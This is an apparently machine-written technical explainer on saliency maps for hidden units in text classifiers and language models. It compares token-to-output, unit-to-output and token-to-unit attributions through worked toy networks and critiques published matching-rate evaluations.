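# Saliency maps for hidden units in text models, and how they differ from attributing an output to the input words

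## Text networks, hidden units and gradients

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of a neural network's input, that estimate how strongly each part affects the network's output. The parts are pixels in an image and words or pieces of words in a text. A map for a text usually appears as a sentence with the influential words shaded. Researchers use these maps to find out why a model gave a particular answer, such as why a classifier labelled a film review negative. Most of the maps come from gradients, which training algorithms also use to adjust a network's weights. Gradients are just as easy to calculate for hidden units, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers can therefore score hidden units by their effect on the output, or words by their effect on a hidden unit.

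### From tokens to a score

Text models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table assigns each token an embedding, a vector of from ten numbers in some early experiments to several thousand in large language models. From the embeddings the network computes further vectors, layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, each number in it is a hidden unit, and the unit's value on a given input is its activation. A classifier turns its last vector into one score per class. A language model turns its last hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary to predict the next token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A saliency map can target either a score or a probability, though a class's probability can also rise merely because the scores of the other classes fell.

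What counts as a single hidden unit depends on the architecture. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, use a typical convolutional network for text. A filter, which is a small block of weights, slides along the document and covers a few neighbouring words at a time. If $x_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, filter $j$ computes

$$h_{j,t} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\tau} w_{j,\tau}\cdot x_{t-\tau} + b_j\Big),$$

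where $\tau$ runs over the words in the window. The values from one filter form a channel, and the hidden unit is $h_{j,t}$, one channel at one position. The network then keeps only the largest value in each channel and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these maxima. This has a consequence for saliency. With 100 channels and a document of 200 words there are roughly 20,000 hidden units, and at most 100 of them can affect the scores under a small change.

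A recurrent network processes the tokens in order and updates one state vector at each step. In the simplest version, the update is $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Vh_{t-1} + b)$. A hidden unit, often called a cell, is one coordinate of that state at one time step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network adds a separate memory, with learned gates that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. A recurrent cell can depend on every token up to its own position, whereas a convolutional unit in the first layer depends only on the words in its window.

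The same is true of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of it, each token position carries a hidden state up through the layers, and every layer adds to that state twice. An attention block adds information from the same and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then adds something computed from the state at that position alone. The feed-forward block consists of neurons. Neuron $u$ computes

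$$n_u = g(h\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

from the hidden state $h$, with $g$ a fixed nonlinear function, and adds the vector $n_u w^{\text{out}}_u$ back to the state. The usual hidden unit in a transformer is one such neuron at one token position.

The coordinates of the hidden state are also hidden units, but there is less reason to expect each one to mean anything. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the first layer's output and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, which would change the coordinates but not the function. A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom, and Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful.

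Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few active units out of a very large number. In a common form, the autoencoder computes $z = \max(0, W_{\text{enc}}h + b)$ and learns to reconstruct $h$ from $z$, with a penalty that keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a learned feature. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input. Because a learned feature is a function of the model's hidden state, one can take its gradient with respect to the tokens even though the feature is not part of the original model.

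### The gradient and its first uses

Let $f$ be the number to explain and $x$ the vector of inputs to it. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists, for each coordinate of $x$, how fast $f$ changes when that coordinate changes slightly and the others stay put. It is a measure of local sensitivity, and it gives the first-order Taylor approximation

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

for a small change $\delta$. If $f$ were linear, say $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the gradient would equal the weights $w$ everywhere and the approximation would be exact. For a deep network it holds only in the neighbourhood of the input in question.

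In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from the linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class. They treated a deep image classifier as linear around one photograph and used the size of each pixel's derivative in the same way. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. They noted that others had already applied a similar technique in Bayesian classification, but the name and the picture of a saliency map in deep learning largely come from their paper.

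The usual reference for text is *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), which applied the derivation to word embeddings in recurrent networks. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas had applied it to a convolutional network some months earlier, in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). They ranked the sentences of film reviews by saliency and kept only the top ones. A separate, simpler classifier reached 83.0% accuracy on full reviews, 82.8% on the most salient fifth of the sentences, and 73.2% on a random fifth.

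### One score per token

Saliency maps are more complicated for text than for images because each token is a vector. A grey pixel has a single derivative, which can be plotted directly. (A colour pixel has three, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest in magnitude.) A token's gradient has one entry per embedding dimension, so a map with one score per token needs a rule for reducing those entries to a single number. Li and colleagues partly avoided this by plotting their sentiment results as grids, with a row for each word and a column for each of its 60 embedding dimensions. For a larger model with 1,000 dimensions, they averaged the magnitudes.

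A common rule takes the length of the gradient vector, as Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, do in their toolkit. This is the gradient norm:

$$s_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f \rVert_2 .$$

It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that raises the target from one that lowers it. The main alternative, gradient times input, takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

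$$s_t = \nabla_{x_t} f\cdot x_t .$$

Denil and colleagues derived the dot product by going back one step before the embedding, to a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The lookup table multiplies this vector into an embedding. The derivative of the target with respect to that 1 is exactly the dot product above, and they used its absolute value. By the Taylor approximation, $s_t$ is also the linear estimate of how far $f$ would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The dot product and the gradient's norm can differ a lot, and which is appropriate depends on what one wants to know. For example, a token with embedding $(2,-1)$ and gradient $(0.5, 1)$ scores about 1.12 by the norm and 0 by the dot product.

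### Where the linear picture breaks

Both scores share the weakness of the Taylor approximation, which Li and colleagues encountered with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simple recurrent network correctly classified it as very negative, but the saliency map highlighted only the second clause, which the network classified as positive on its own. The network must have relied on the first clause, so the map was wrong about what mattered. A year later, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) described the method's assumption of a linear score as overly strong.

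*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the gradient misses an input that matters. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though only $x$ could have raised $f$ to 1. Similarly, when a network is already certain of its answer, small changes to the decisive word may no longer change the score.

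Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. One chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input:

$$s_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in $f$. This holds in general. The scores of all tokens satisfy

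$$\sum_t s_t = f(x) - f(x'),$$

a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus: at each point of the path, the rate at which $f$ changes is the sum of the tokens' separate terms, so integrating the terms recovers the total change. In practice one replaces the integral by a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5% in most cases, used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, and advise checking that the scores really do add up. The check only works with the signed scores above. The toolkit of Wallace and colleagues applies the norm here as well, and norms do not add up to the change in the target.

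Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. They found that "how many" counted toward a numeric answer, as it should, but the name "charles" counted toward a yes-or-no answer.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline, which is harder to choose for text than for images. A black image is a legitimate input, but the usual baseline for text, a row of all-zero embeddings, doesn't correspond to any sentence, and neither do the points on the line between it and the real text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. That seems reasonable, but the choice of baseline still affects the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x_1,x_2)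 = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, the two inputs get ½ each, while from $(1,0)$ they get 0 and 1. Both results are correct, because each divides up the change in $f$ from a different starting point. Theory also singles out the method less firmly than its inventors first claimed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer new characterizations.

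### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for images, starts from the target's value and passes it down the network one layer at a time. Suppose unit $k$ has already received relevance $R_k$, and each unit $i$ in the layer below has activation $a_i$ and reaches $k$ through the weight $w_{ik}$. Then unit $i$ gets

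$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{h} a_{h} w_{hk}}\,R_k ,$$

that is, a share of each $R_k$ in proportion to what it put in. If $k$ has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, they receive 8 and −2. The total is still 6, and under the basic rule it stays the same from layer to layer down to the embeddings. There Arras and colleagues add up the relevance of a word's dimensions to get its score. They also need special provisions along the way. At the step that keeps only the largest value in a channel, the position that supplied it takes all the relevance, and a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Transformers need further rules of their own.

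Keeping the total constant is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues construct a sharing rule that satisfies it but gives every input's score the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction. The rule above therefore needs some other justification. For networks built from linear layers and the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, without added constants, it gives the same scores as gradient times input, which Sarpong and Commey list among the known equivalences. In other networks the scores can differ.

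Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. This is a defect for scores on input tokens, but it matters less for hidden units, because two such networks may have different hidden units, and a map of the units necessarily depends on how the network does its computation. Getting values for hidden units also takes no extra computation, because relevance propagation scores every hidden unit it passes through, and the backward pass for an ordinary gradient computes the gradient at each layer on its way to the embeddings.

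## Three maps that are easily confused

Computing a gradient requires a target, the number to explain, and a place, the vector we vary. So far the target has been an output score and the place the token embeddings. If we use a hidden layer as the place instead, we get a score for each unit in that layer. We can also keep the embeddings as the place and make a hidden unit the target, which gives the input text with each token shaded by its score. People use the phrase "saliency map for hidden units" for both.

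### The definitions

Let $S$ be the output score, $x_t$ the embedding of the token at position $t$, and $h_1,\dots,h_m$ the activations of all the hidden units in one layer. With gradient times input as the method, the token-to-output map is

$$s_t(S) = \nabla_{x_t} S\cdot x_t ,$$

the unit-to-output map is

$$c_j = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}\,h_j ,$$

and the token-to-unit map for unit $j$ is

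$$s_t(h_j) = \nabla_{x_t} h_j\cdot x_t .$$

The token-to-output map is ordinary input attribution, with one score per token. The unit-to-output map has one score per hidden unit and none for tokens. A token-to-unit map also has one score per token, but each hidden unit has its own map. In the convolutional network described earlier, with 200 words and about 20,000 hidden units, the token-to-output map has 200 scores and the unit-to-output map has 20,000. The token-to-unit maps have 4 million scores in total, nearly all zero because each unit depends only on the few words in its window.

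The names used in software make confusion more likely. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the neural network framework PyTorch, lists the three maps in its *Algorithm Descriptions* as primary, layer and neuron attribution. "Neuron attribution" there means the token-to-unit map, although the name suggests that neurons receive the scores. Scores for neurons come under "layer attribution".

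According to the library's paper, *Captum* (2020), the layer and neuron versions are mostly slight modifications of the primary algorithms. One computes a unit-to-output map by treating the hidden layer as the input. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) does this for transformer language models, with six methods. One computes a token-to-unit map by treating the unit as the output. Any of the methods in the previous section then applies with little change.

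One has to specify a hidden unit more carefully than an output class, by choosing the layer, the unit, usually the token position, and whether the target is the unit's value before or after its nonlinearity. The functions in Captum's *Neuron Attribution* have a setting for the last choice. They also accept a range of neurons as the target, but then return a single map for the sum of their activations.

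### A network for "not good"

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how the maps differ. It reads a text as two counts: $u_1$ is the number of times "good" occurs and $u_2$ the number of times "not" occurs. It ignores word order and all other words. Writing ReLU for the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, the network computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(u_1),\qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-1.5),\qquad S = h_1 - 2h_2 ,$$

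where a higher $S$ means a more positive text. The text "good" scores 1. On "not good" we have $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, so $S = 0$, and the negation has cancelled the praise. The counts take the place of embeddings here, and since each word occurs once, the score of a count is also the score of the word.

These are the token scores on "not good" for each of the three targets. Integrated gradients use a baseline of zero for both counts.

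| Target | Value | Gradient times input: "good" | Gradient times input: "not" | Integrated gradients: "good" | Integrated gradients: "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0 | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row is the token-to-output map, and the other two are token-to-unit maps. The unit-to-output map doesn't fit in this table because its scores are for the units rather than the tokens. Unit $h_1$ contributes $1\times 1 = +1$ to $S$, and unit $h_2$ contributes $-2\times 0.5 = -1$.

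"Good" raises both units, but $h_2$ has twice the weight of $h_1$ and the opposite sign, so at this text a little more "good" lowers $S$. The gradient-times-input scores for $S$ show only this net effect, and someone who saw only them might wrongly conclude that the network treats "good" as a negative word. The two token-to-unit maps, together with the signs of the units' effects on $S$, show that "good" acts through two opposing paths.

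The scores for $S$ also don't add up to $S$, since they total −3 while $S$ is 0. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions, and that constants added inside the network contribute a share of the output that isn't assigned to any input. Here the constant of −1.5 is multiplied by a weight of −2 on its way to $S$, which adds the missing 3. The unit contributions add up to $S$ only because $S$ is a linear function of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with no constant of its own.

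### How the chain rule joins the maps

The chain rule of calculus gives the exact relation between the three:

$$\nabla_{x_t} S\cdot x_t \;=\; \sum_{j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}\,\big(\nabla_{x_t} h_j\cdot x_t\big).$$

A token's score for the output is the sum, over the units of one layer, of each unit's effect on the output times the token's effect on that unit. On "not good", the effects of $h_1$ and $h_2$ on $S$ are 1 and −2. The score for "good" is $1\times1 + (-2)\times1 = -1$, and the score for "not" is $1\times0 + (-2)\times1 = -2$.

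The factor in front is the gradient, −2 for $h_2$. Using the contribution, −1, instead would give the wrong answer. The two numbers suit different purposes, which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model of an investor's future capital, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where the next pound should go. But if almost all the money is in the first investment, most of the capital may still come from there, and only the products of gradient and amount would show this.

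For hidden units, there is another reason to distinguish the two. Tripling the weights into $h_1$ and dividing its outgoing weight by three leaves $S$ unchanged for every text. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $h_1$ falls to a third and the scores in its token-to-unit map triple, but the unit's contribution stays at +1. So a unit with larger scores in its token-to-unit map isn't necessarily more important, or even more sensitive in any useful sense, than a unit with smaller ones.

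The sum also has to cover every route from the tokens to the output, as the two units in the small network do. The neurons in one feed-forward block of a transformer don't cover every route, because the hidden state also passes around the block directly to the next layer. A sum over those neurons gives only the part of a token's score that went through them. The whole score requires either the full hidden states at that layer, at all positions, or an extra term for the route around the block.

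Integrated gradients obey the same relation at each point of the path, but one cannot in general multiply the finished maps. The average of a product is not the product of the averages, and both a unit's effect on the output and a token's effect on the unit may change along the path. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore keep the product inside the integral. With $x'$ as the baseline and both gradients taken at the same point of the path, the part of token $t$'s score that flows through unit $j$ is

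$$\text{Cond}_{t,j} = (x_t-x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_j}\,\nabla_{x_t} h_j\; d\alpha ,$$

which they call conductance.

On the path from no words to "not good", both counts rise together from 0 to 1, and $h_2$ stays off until they reach 0.75. Its gradient with respect to each count is therefore 1 over the last quarter of the path, which gives the 0.25 for each word in the table. The effects of $h_1$ and $h_2$ on $S$ are constant here, so the conductances are easy to find. "Good" contributes $+1$ through $h_1$ and $-0.5$ through $h_2$, a total of $+0.5$. "Not" contributes nothing through $h_1$ and $-0.5$ through $h_2$.

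Conductance is easy to mistake for a token-to-unit map because Captum lists "neuron conductance" among its neuron attributions, and it gives one score per token for a chosen neuron. For $h_2$, the conductances of "not" and "good" are both −0.5, while the integrated gradients of $h_2$ itself are both +0.25. The integrated gradients describe what turns the unit on. The conductances are also correct, but they measure how the two words affect the output through the unit. A reader who took them for a token-to-unit map would wrongly think that "not" and "good" suppress $h_2$.

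### The same unit on another text

Each of these maps applies only to the text it was computed on. On "good" alone, the sum inside $h_2$ is −0.5, so the unit is off, and its gradient, its token-to-unit map and its contribution to $S$ are all zero. The gradient of $S$ with respect to $u_1$ is +1, compared with −1 on "not good". The effect of "good" on $h_1$ is the same in both texts. The gradient for "good" changes sign only because adding "not" switches $h_2$ on.

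An empty map means only that small changes to this text leave the unit at zero. The unit can still depend on the word. If the target is the value before the ReLU, "good" gets a score of 1 on the same text, and a text with "good" twice turns $h_2$ on without any negation. The unit responds to any two of the counted words, but someone who computed its map only on "not good" could easily mistake it for a negation detector.

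### Two networks with the same output map

In principle one might hope to work backwards from the output map to the units. The chain rule already makes this look doubtful, since the two numbers in a sum do not follow from their total. A second network makes the argument exact. It computes

$$k_1 = \text{ReLU}(u_1+u_2),\qquad k_2 = \text{ReLU}(u_2),\qquad S = k_1 - k_2 - 2h_2 ,$$

with the same $h_2$ as before. The argument then goes as follows.

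1. An output map depends only on the text and on the function that takes texts to $S$.

2. The two networks compute the same $S$ for every text.

3. So the two networks have the same output map for every text.

4. Their unit maps differ.

Hence no procedure can recover the unit maps from output maps alone, because it would have to return two different answers from identical information.

The first premise is nearly part of the definition. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) formally defines an attribution method as a rule that takes a function and an input vector and returns a score for each input feature, with no reference to hidden units. Sundararajan and colleagues make the premise an explicit requirement called implementation invariance, which means that networks that compute the same function must receive the same scores. Gradients meet this requirement because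 the chain rule gives the same derivative whichever intermediate quantities it goes through. Integrated gradients therefore meet it too, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say the same of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

The second premise holds because word counts are never negative, so $k_1 = u_1+u_2$ and $k_2 = u_2$, which gives $k_1 - k_2 = u_1 = h_1$. The networks would disagree at $u_1=-1$, $u_2=2$, but no text has those counts.

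One can check the third step directly on "not good". In the second network the effects of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $h_2$ on $S$ are 1, −1 and −2. The sum for "good" is $1\times1 + (-1)\times0 + (-2)\times1 = -1$, and for "not" it is $1\times1 + (-1)\times1 + (-2)\times1 = -2$, as before. Integrated gradients agree as well, at +0.5 and −0.5, because the path from zero never leaves the region where the two functions are equal. (If a text lacks "not", $k_2$ is at the corner of its ReLU and its derivative is a matter of convention, but multiplying by a count of zero removes the difference.)

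The fourth premise is clear from the units' own numbers on "not good", with gradient times input for the last three columns:

| Network | Unit | Activation | Contribution to $S$ | Score of "good" | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $h_1$ | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| First | $h_2$ | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | $k_1$ | 2 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | $k_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | $h_2$ | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

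The first network has a unit that responds only to "good". The second has no such unit, since $k_1$ and $h_2$ respond to both words and $k_2$ responds only to "not". The contributions also differ. More data would not distinguish the networks, because they have the same output and output map for every possible text. Deleting words and observing $S$ would not distinguish them either, because by the second premise the results must be the same for both. Access to the hidden units would distinguish them, but anyone with that access can compute the unit maps directly.

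The second network is artificial, and exact duplicates of this kind are probably rare among trained models. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more freedom than its task requires may compute the same function with several different settings of its weights, and that training can end at any of them, depending for instance on the starting values. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes a similar point about a method that looks for interactions between inputs in a network's first layer, since two networks may represent exactly the same function with very different first layers.

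We can also build an example from any network by adding two identical hidden units with opposite weights into the next layer. Their effects cancel, so the output and the output map stay the same for every input, but the new units can have any token-to-unit map we choose. This example is less convincing than the one with $k_1$ and $k_2$ because the added pair contributes nothing to the output, whereas removing any one of the three units in the earlier example would change $S$ for some text.

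### Methods that depend on the wiring

The first premise is false for relevance propagation and for a related method, DeepLIFT, because their scores also depend on the wiring. DeepLIFT runs the network on the real input and on a baseline, and replaces the slope of each nonlinearity by the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with

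$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which are equal for all inputs. At $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$, with a baseline of zero, both have the value 1. In $f$ the argument of the outer ReLU moves from −1 to 1 while its output moves from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ there and gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$ the outer slope is 1, and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both cases.

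The two sentiment networks show that the output map of one such method, DeepLIFT, cannot in general reveal the hidden units. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's slope is 1 for $h_1$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ and 0.25 for $h_2$, and on "not good" both networks get +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", even though their hidden units differ. So the conclusion holds for DeepLIFT without the first premise.

The result of relevance propagation depends largely on the sharing rule. Ancona and colleagues prove that the equivalence with gradient times input also holds for ReLU networks with added constants if the rule counts those constants in the denominator, so this version cannot separate the two sentiment networks either. Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods accordingly marks implementation invariance as conditional for both relevance propagation and DeepLIFT. The phrase "not good" is a degenerate case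 for the equivalence. The value to share out is 0, so with the small constant in the denominator every unit and every word gets 0, and the map is blank even though the units contribute +1 and −1.

Other rules do give different results when the same function is wired differently. One is the $z^+$ rule, which passes relevance only to units that contributed positively. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies it to an image classifier in which parts of the image have no connection to the output being explained. Adding neurons whose contributions cancel leaves the function unchanged but moves nearly all of the relevance onto the disconnected parts.

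The sentiment networks show a milder version. For the text "good, not good", $u_1=2$ and $u_2=1$, and the score to explain is the negative score $-S$, which is 1. In the first network, only $h_2$ contributes positively, so it receives all the relevance. This is divided between the words in proportion to their counts, with ⅔ going to "good" and ⅓ to "not". In the second network, $k_2$ also contributes positively and receives ¼ of the relevance, leaving ¾ for $h_2$. Each word then gets ½.

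So this output map carries some information about the wiring. But the ½ for "not" combines ¼ that came through $k_2$ with ¼ that came through $h_2$, and the map does not separate them. This is not specific to the example, because these methods add up contributions from different paths. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient between any two units as a sum over all the paths connecting them, where each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes at its nonlinearities. In their reformulation, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT replace the slopes but keep the sum. (The formula does not cover networks that multiply activations together, as the gates of an LSTM do, and in those networks DeepLIFT also loses completeness.) The $z^+$ rule changes the shares differently, but it also adds up what reaches a token from all the units above it.

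To learn about one unit, we have to stop before that final addition or start from a different target. In relevance propagation, the hidden units' scores from the output pass already form a unit-to-output map. For a token-to-unit map, we start a new pass at the unit and distribute its activation as relevance. On "not good", the pass from $S$ gives a blank map, but a pass from $h_2$ under the basic rule gives each word 0.25.

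## How much each hidden unit contributes to the output

The unit-to-output score $c_j$ is the gradient of $S$ at a hidden unit times the unit's activation. By the Taylor approximation, it estimates how far $S$ would fall if the unit's activation dropped to zero on the same text. Switching the unit off and rerunning the network would measure this fall directly, but that takes a separate run for every unit, whereas a single backward pass gives all the estimates. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers typically use gradient scores to shortlist units, which they then test by intervention.

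Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019) first used the phrase "saliency maps for hidden units" for text models, in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*. They also used the saliency scores to choose which parts of a hidden layer to examine more closely. They knew of no earlier work on the hidden neurons of text models, although Dhamdhere and colleagues had studied the filters of a sentiment network the year before.

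### Scoring positions in a convolutional classifier

Yuan and colleagues trained two convolutional networks. One classifies one-sentence film reviews from the MR dataset as positive or negative, and the other sorts AG's News items into world, sports, business, and science or technology. The review network has three convolutional layers, with 128 channels in the first, and the news network has four, with 512 in the first. Every filter covers five neighbouring positions. The review network reached 79.96% accuracy on test data and the news network 92.05%, close to the 81.50% and 91.45% of the published convolutional networks used as baselines.

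They score whole positions instead of single units. If $a_i$ is the vector of all the channels' activations at position $i$ of a layer, the score is

$$\text{Score}_i = \nabla_{a_i} S\cdot a_i ,$$

which is the sum of the contributions $c_j$ of all the units at that position. This keeps the map small. The review network's first layer gets at most 56 scores instead of about 7,000. The disadvantage is that opposing contributions cancel, so a position where one channel contributes +5 and another −5 gets the same score as a position that contributes nothing.

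For each test sentence, they kept the three highest-scoring positions in the first layer. Each first-layer position depends on only five words, so it can be shown as a box around part of the sentence.

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for multiplying the gradient by the activation. The first, which is correct, is that a gradient by itself measures only sensitivity to small changes. The second is that training fixes the weights, so the gradient at a given position "is fixed and does not depend on the input", and only the activation can make the score specific to a sentence. This would be true if everything above the position were linear, as the last step is, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pooled values. But the first layer of the review network has two more convolutional layers with ReLUs and a max-pooling layer above it. A ReLU passes the gradient down only if it is on,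 and max-pooling passes it only to the position that supplied the maximum. Both conditions depend on the sentence, so the gradient does too, just as adding "not" to "good" changed a gradient from +1 to −1 in the small network above. Yuan and colleagues also call the relation between a layer's activations and the class score highly non-linear, which is incompatible with a fixed gradient.

The mistake probably didn't affect their scores, because their formula takes the derivative at the layer's actual activations, and standard software recomputes it for each sentence. It would affect someone who computed the gradient once and reused it for other sentences. It also matters for interpreting the map, because two sentences can produce identical activations at a position and still give it different scores. Words outside the position's window determine which ReLUs are active and which positions supply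 the maximum.

### What a position detects

A score shows how much a position matters but not what it responds to. A token-to-unit map would be one way to find out, but it can only divide credit among the five words in the window. Yuan and colleagues wanted to describe what the position had detected, since several words may combine to convey one meaning. They used activation maximisation, a technique from image models that starts from a random input and changes it by gradient ascent until a chosen unit responds strongly. The network's weights stay the same. In an image model, the result is a picture that a person can look at.

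Running this procedure for each of 128 or 512 channels would be slow, so they run it once for the whole position. Let $a$ be the activations at the position on the real sentence, and $a'(X)$ the activations at the same position on a synthetic input $X$, whose vectors in the position's window are $x_1,\dots,x_N$. They maximise

$$a\cdot a'(X)\;-\;\lambda_1\lVert X\rVert_2^2\;+\;\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p,q}\frac{x_p\cdot x_q}{\lVert x_p\rVert\,\lVert x_q\rVert} .$$

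The first term is large when the synthetic input excites the channels that the real sentence excited. Without the second term, the procedure would never converge, because lengthening the vectors would keep increasing the first term. The third term is proportional to the total cosine similarity between the vectors, and it pushes them to point in the same direction so that their average remains meaningful. For the reviews, $\lambda_1$ is 0.004 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.02, and for the news both are half as large.

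The result is a handful of vectors that match no actual words. Yuan and colleagues average them and look up the words whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the average. They do this because words with similar meanings tend to have nearby embeddings.

In the first layer, the only one they examined in this way, one can work out roughly what the optimisation finds. If we leave out the similarity term, the derivative is zero when

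$$X = \frac{1}{2\lambda_1}\sum_{k\in K} a_k W_k ,$$

where $W_k$ contains the weights of filter $k$ and $K$ is the set of channels that the synthetic input itself switches on. The synthetic input is therefore a blend of filters, each weighted by how strongly it responded to the real sentence. One could probably get something similar by adding up the filters directly, though in deeper layers there is no such shortcut.

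The formula also leaves out the class score, so a channel that is strongly active but irrelevant to the class, or that counts against it, affects the synthetic input as much as an equally active channel that supports the class. The retrieved words therefore describe what the position represents, which may not be why it received a high saliency score. Weighting each channel by its contribution $c_k$ instead of its activation would make the words better reflect the reason for that score.

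In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the network correctly classified the review "Plays like one of those conversations that comic book guy on the simpsons has" as negative, although it contains no openly negative word. They show 22 retrieved words for its top three positions. About ten are negative, such as "unwatchable", "brainless", "terribly" and "awkward", which is surely more than a random draw from the vocabulary would give. But the list also includes "ship", "painted", "jonah" and "chen", and one position has only "flounders", "ship", "shifting" and "voices". Yuan and colleagues conclude that the positions have a negative meaning, which seems doubtful for that position but reasonable for the other two.

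### The matching rate

To test the method on a larger scale, Yuan and colleagues took the five nearest words for each of the three positions and fed all fifteen to the same network as if they were a sentence. They counted a match when the network assigned these words to the same class as the original text. The matching rate was 0.934 for the reviews and 0.843 for the news, which they took as evidence that the interpretations are reasonable for most texts.

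Yuan and colleagues report no baseline, so these numbers are hard to interpret. If the network favored no class on random input, fifteen random words would match about half the time with two balanced classes and about a quarter of the time with four. Both reported rates are well above these levels, the news rate by more than the review rate. They say their method performs better on the reviews and attribute this to the greater length of the news items, but the larger number of news classes may explain the difference just as well.

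A more serious problem, which a random-word baseline wouldn't fix, is that the test doesn't depend on getting the individual positions right. A method that returned the same fifteen negative words for every review classified as negative, and the same fifteen positive words for all the others, would have a matching rate close to 1 but provide no information about any hidden unit. A better control would compare the retrieved words with words retrieved for other texts of the same class, or for low-scoring positions in the same text.

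Some agreement is also built into the procedure. The chosen positions contributed most to the predicted class, and the synthetic input is designed to reproduce their activations. Words close to that input should push the same network toward the same class, whether or not they mean anything to a human reader. The matching rate shows that the retrieved words carry class information that this network can use, but it doesn't test the saliency scores. Testing those would require switching off the three chosen positions and comparing the effect with switching off three others, which Yuan and colleagues did not do.

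### Synthetic inputs for other text neurons

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) provide evidence on whether the nearest words describe a synthetic input well. They used two recurrent networks trained on image captions, one that predicts the next word and one that predicts visual features of the scene. When they optimised the embeddings freely, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. When they replaced each vector with its nearest word, the word sequences activated the neurons less than the best sequences they found by searching the captions.

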